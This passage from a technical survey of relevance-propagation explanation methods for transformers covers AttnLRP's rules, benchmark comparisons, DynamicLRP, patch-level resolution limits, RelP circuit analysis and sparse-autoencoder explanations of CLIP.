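**Matrix products.** AttnLRP divides each term of the sum equally between its two factors. In the example, the term 0.75 · 4 gives 1.5 each to the attention weight and the value, and the other term gives 1 to each of its factors. The total is 5 again. The equal split is also the Shapley value with a baseline of zero, since a product is zero if either factor is missing.

The rule for normalisation treats the divisor as a constant, so the division passes relevance on unchanged. An earlier method, CP-LRP (2022), did this as a heuristic, and Achtibat and colleagues derive it from deep Taylor decomposition with a reference point at zero.

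**Softmax.** Let x_i be the inputs, s_i the outputs and R′_i the relevance that arrives at each output. Then

R_i = x_i · (R′_i − s_i · Σ_j R′_j)

This is gradient × input applied to the softmax alone. For inputs of 1.10 and 0, the outputs are 0.75 and 0.25. If the outputs have relevances of 3 and −1, the first input gets 1.10 · (3 − 0.75 · 2) = 1.65 and the second gets 0. The remaining 0.35 goes to the constant part. An input of 0 never receives relevance, which prevents the explosion.

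One weakness of the softmax rule, which the derivation doesn't remove, is that adding the same constant to every input can change the map without changing the network's output. For example, adding 1 to both inputs leaves the attention weights the same but changes the relevances to 3.15 and −1.5.

CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and gives all the relevance to the values. This avoids propagating relevance through the softmax, but leaves queries and keys without scores.

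Activation functions pass relevance on unchanged, as in other networks, and linear layers use the ε rule. For vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues replace the ε rule with the γ rule in the patch embedding and in the linear layers outside attention, because the maps are otherwise noisy. They didn't see this noise in language models, whose maps were already very sparse, and suspect this is because text is discrete.

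With these rules, LRP's basic rule is no longer equivalent to gradient × input. The two methods give different scores in a transformer even without γ, so LRP has more room to improve on the gradient than it does in a ReLU network.

### AttnLRP compared with other methods

The main test removes pixels or words in two orders, from highest score to lowest and from lowest to highest, and measures the area between the two output curves. With AttnLRP on ViT-B/16, the class score averaged 1.48 when the highest-scoring pixels went first and 7.67 when the lowest-scoring ones did, so the area is 6.19. The image tests used 3,200 photographs, and the LLaMa 2 test used 4,000 Wikipedia passages. For Mixtral 8x7B, a language model that routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks, the table gives the share of questions for which the highest-scoring word was in the correct answer. Higher values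 in the table are better for both measures.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | LLaMa 2, next word | Mixtral, answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 0.96 | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | −0.10 | −2.22 | 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM on attention weights | 0.27 | 0.19 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | 1.41 | −3.49 | 0.05 |
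| Rollout weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 2.86 | 9.79 | 0.91 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | – | – |
| CP-LRP with ε | 2.53 | 4.96 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| CP-LRP with γ | 6.06 | 6.97 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 7.17 | 10.93 | 0.96 |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from 2,000 altered copies of each image.

AttnLRP scores best in every column, but for different reasons. On ViT-B/16, switching from the ε rule to the γ rule raises CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06, while AttnLRP's own rules for softmax and products add only 0.13. The benefit for images therefore comes mostly from reducing noise, as it did in convolutional networks. AttnLRP's rules matter much more on Mixtral. Using them in the attention layers raises the share of answers found from 0.50 to 0.70. Extending them to products in the feed-forward layers raises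 it to 0.78, and extending them to the routing raises it to 0.96.

The comparison favours AttnLRP somewhat on images, because Achtibat and colleagues chose its rules and γ values with the same kind of removal test that the comparison uses. They also tuned SmoothGrad and the rollout methods, but ran integrated gradients with a default of only 20 steps. They warn that other models may need different γ values.

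The Grad-CAM result depends on how the method is adapted. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) lists several places in a transformer that could supply the "channels", including patch tokens, attention weights and the outputs of the feed-forward layers, so a poor result for one version is only weak evidence against the others.

### Tests by other groups

An August 2026 benchmark, *Does Explainability Transfer?*, used the patch-token version of Grad-CAM. The table gives its results for ViT-B/16. Sparseness is similar to the Gini index. The pointing game uses the box around each object, which a random point hits 61% of the time. Sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly, so lower is better.

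| Method | Sparseness | Pointing game | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.692 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Gradient × input | 0.677 | 0.64 | 3.29 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.650 | 0.64 | 1.11 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.406 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.706 | 0.93 | 1.94 |
| Attention rollout | 0.126 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.870 | 0.87 | 1.68 |

AttnLRP localizes relevance much better than gradient × input and integrated gradients, and is more stable than both. But it is hardly sparser than gradient × input, and Grad-CAM and LIME are sparser still. According to the benchmark, methods with a coarse resolution can look sparse for that reason alone. The benchmark also takes the absolute value of every score, which hides any advantage from getting the signs right. Every method scored close to zero on its main faithfulness measure, including AttnLRP at −0.009, so that measure could not separate them.

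Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) tested four vision transformers in *DAVE*. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the highest-scoring location fell in the correct region.

| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT III-B | DINO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 32.7 | 30.3 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 39.9 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 37.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.3 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 33.1 |
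| AttnLRP | 58.4 | 54.6 | 53.8 | 37.5 |
| Chefer-LRP | 55.0 | 55.5 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| DAVE | 60.2 | 63.5 | 65.8 | 51.3 |

AttnLRP clearly beats the gradient methods on three networks but barely beats integrated gradients on DINO-B, which learned from unlabelled images. Chefer-LRP combines attention weights, gradients and LRP-like scores, and its maps have one value per patch. By another measure, the share of attribution inside the object's box, these maps did better (80–82%) than AttnLRP's pixel-level maps (61–78%).

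DAVE, the new method in the paper, closely resembles LRP. It treats attention weights, normalisation and the gating effect of activation functions as constants and multiplies the resulting gradient by the input, which amounts to CP-LRP with the basic rule. It then averages the result over 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image. DAVE's better results suggest that averaging removes noise that AttnLRP's γ rule leaves in the map, but averaging requires 50 backward passes.

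### DynamicLRP

Applying LRP to a new transformer takes programming work. The software for AttnLRP needs an adapted copy of each type of model, and *Does Explainability Transfer?* could use it on only one of seven vision transformers because the software has no rules for the forms of attention in the other six. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) left LRP out of its tests on ViT-B/16 for lack of a direct extension, although AttnLRP had appeared the year before.

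*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) proposes DynamicLRP, which defines rules for 47 elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of for whole layers. It follows the computation graph, the record of operations that deep learning software keeps for calculating gradients. It therefore needs no new rules for any architecture built from these operations.

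The graph stores only what the gradient needs, which is sometimes too little for LRP. For c = a + b, both derivatives are 1, so the software doesn't keep a and b. LRP needs them to divide the relevance of c. DynamicLRP handles this in four steps:

1. It creates a placeholder, called a promise, for the missing values.
2. It continues down both branches until it reaches operations whose results it can recover from stored values.
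3. It recomputes a and b from these results.
4. It divides the relevance and passes it down the branches it has already explored.

Skip connections can create two branches that each need the other to be processed first, in which case the program temporarily relaxes its usual order. The total computation is still proportional to that of an ordinary backward pass.

For a sum a + b, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to the absolute values of a and b. This avoids division by numbers near zero but loses the signs. If a layer contributes −3, a skip connection contributes 4 and their sum has a relevance of 1, the basic rule assigns −3 to the layer and 4 to the skip connection, whereas the absolute-value rule assigns 0.43 and 0.57. Bach and colleagues' 2015 counterexample also loses the signs, and this flaw could matter a great deal in transformers, where every block contains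 two such sums.

In a removal test on 1,000 images with ViT-B/16, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46, compared with 0.10 for integrated gradients and −0.003 for gradient × input. DynamicLRP was faster than AttnLRP (9.7 maps per second against 6.0) but used more memory (1.6 gigabytes against 0.96). On the convolutional network VGG16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77, an established LRP program 1.69 and SmoothGrad 1.50. When models answered questions about a text, the word that DynamicLRP scored highest was in the correct answer 94% of the time with RoBERTa-large and 95% with Flan-T5-large.

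The very low results for the gradient methods on ViT-B/16 may be partly due to the test design. The test removed whole patches and ranked each one by its highest pixel score, so a single noisy pixel could decide a patch's rank. Averaging the scores would have been fairer to noisy methods, as Rao and colleagues' experiment with blurred maps suggests.

Lee and Millan Arias also checked 15 networks for speech, text, images and combinations of these, and had rules for 31,440 of the 31,465 operations (99.92%). This shows that the program can run on them, but they tested whether the maps are faithful on only four networks. Users still have to choose parameters. For ViT-B/16, DynamicLRP skipped the softmax and used γ = 130 in the patch embedding, where AttnLRP had used 0.25.

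### Are the maps still exact to the pixel?

AttnLRP gives every pixel its own score, so its maps are pixel-exact in the weakest sense. But all pixels of a patch enter the network through one token, and the network applies the same embedding weights to every patch. For example, an image of an evenly grey wall might have a pixel value of 1 everywhere and patches of only two pixels, embedded with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If one patch's token has a relevance of 1 and its neighbour's has 0.5, the basic rule gives the four pixels scores of 0.8, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. The map of this uniform wall then has a repeating pattern from the embedding weights and a jump at the border between the patches.

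*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports such patch-shaped structure in gradient-based maps of a vision transformer, but not in those of the two ResNets it tested, and concludes that patch size limits the effective resolution. Achtibat and colleagues saw a checkerboard pattern with almost every method they tried on ViT-B/16, most strongly with the attention-based ones. Wróbel and colleagues trace these grids to the patch embedding and to attention, and point out that the grids stay much the same from image to image, so they explain little about any single prediction.

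In an example from the same paper, AttnLRP highlighted different features after a 5° rotation and a shift of 20 pixels across and 8 down. A shift that isn't a multiple of 16 pixels makes the patch borders cut the object in new places. If the network's prediction stays the same but fine details of the map change, those details are poor evidence of what the network used.

Users who want to avoid false detail could apply the flat rule at the patch embedding. In the wall example, this gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which shows the true resolution. Averaging over shifted images, as DAVE does, is better when the position inside a patch matters.

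### Concepts and circuits in language models

AttnLRP also scores the units inside a transformer, so it can serve as the upper pass of a concept explanation. Achtibat and colleagues used it on the prompt "The ice bear lives in the" to find a unit in the language model Phi-1.5 that responds to texts about cold. When they switched this unit off and strongly amplified a unit for sweets, the model continued with a candy store instead of "Arctic". This shows that the units influence the output, but Achtibat and colleagues did not check whether gradients would have found the same units.

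*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared LRP with the gradient, using activation patching as the standard. Activation patching replaces one component's activation with its activation for a different prompt and measures how the output changes, which takes a new run for every component. Attribution patching approximates this by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient. RelP replaces the gradient with LRP's coefficient, which is a unit's relevance divided by its activation. Both approximations need two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together.

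The researchers used 100 pairs of prompts about one person giving an object to another, with the two names swapped. The table gives each shortcut's correlation with activation patching, first for the gradient and then for RelP. The residual stream is the running total that the skip connections carry through the network.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
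| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
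| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

RelP was more accurate than the gradient in 23 of the 24 comparisons, often by a wide margin. For attention outputs, however, the gradient already reached at least 0.93 in five of the eight models, and in GPT-2 small it did slightly better than RelP. RelP was also much less accurate on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, than on the other models.

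RelP used LRP's rules for normalisation, activation functions and gates, the basic rule for linear layers, and no rule for attention. Its advantage therefore can't come from the γ rule or AttnLRP's softmax rule. Normalisation is a likely source. Suppose a layer divides x1 by the length of the vector (x1, x2) = (3, 4), which gives 3/5 = 0.6. Replacing x1 with −3 changes the result by −1.2. The gradient is 0.128, so attribution patching predicts a change of −0.77, while treating the divisor as a constant gives the true change, −6/5 = −1.2. For a small change in x1 from 3 to 2.9, however, the true effect is −0.013, which the gradient predicts correctly, while the constant divisor gives −0.02. LRP's rule should therefore help most when a patch changes a token's vector a lot without changing its length.

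RelP was also tested on finding circuits, which are small sets of components that together produce a behaviour. The components here were features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions. On Pythia-70M and the task of matching a verb to its subject, circuits found by RelP were about as faithful as those found by integrated gradients with 10 steps. With either method, about 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance. LRP's main benefit here was that it needed less computation.

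### Components of CLIP

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) explained CLIP, a model that compares images with text, without using LRP. They trained sparse autoencoders with 30,000 components on the class token after the last block. They then scored each component by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output, which was the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the vector for a class name.

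Two tests compared the scores on 100 classes with 50 images each. One switched components off in order of importance, and the other started with all of them off and restored the most important first. Activation × gradient did best in both tests, ahead of integrated gradients and of activation multiplied by the "Logit Lens" score, which measures how well a component on its own matches the text.

That last result is relevant to LRP because layer normalisation and cosine similarity both divide by the size of a vector. The gradient includes a correction for how each component changes that size. LRP's normalisation rule would drop this correction, leaving something close to activation × Logit Lens, apart from the lengths of the components' vectors. The gradient may work well here because each component is only a small part of the token, so switching it off is a small change, while patching in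 the residual stream replaces the whole token. A direct comparison would have to include LRP, preferably at an earlier layer of CLIP, where several attention layers lie between the components and the output.

The simpler method was enough for Dreyer and colleagues to find a real fault in a skin cancer classifier built on CLIP. Components for red and pink backgrounds counted as evidence against melanoma, and adding red to the images lowered the accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9%. After they retrained the classifier with random variation along the red component's direction, adding red lowered the accuracy by only about 5 percentage points.
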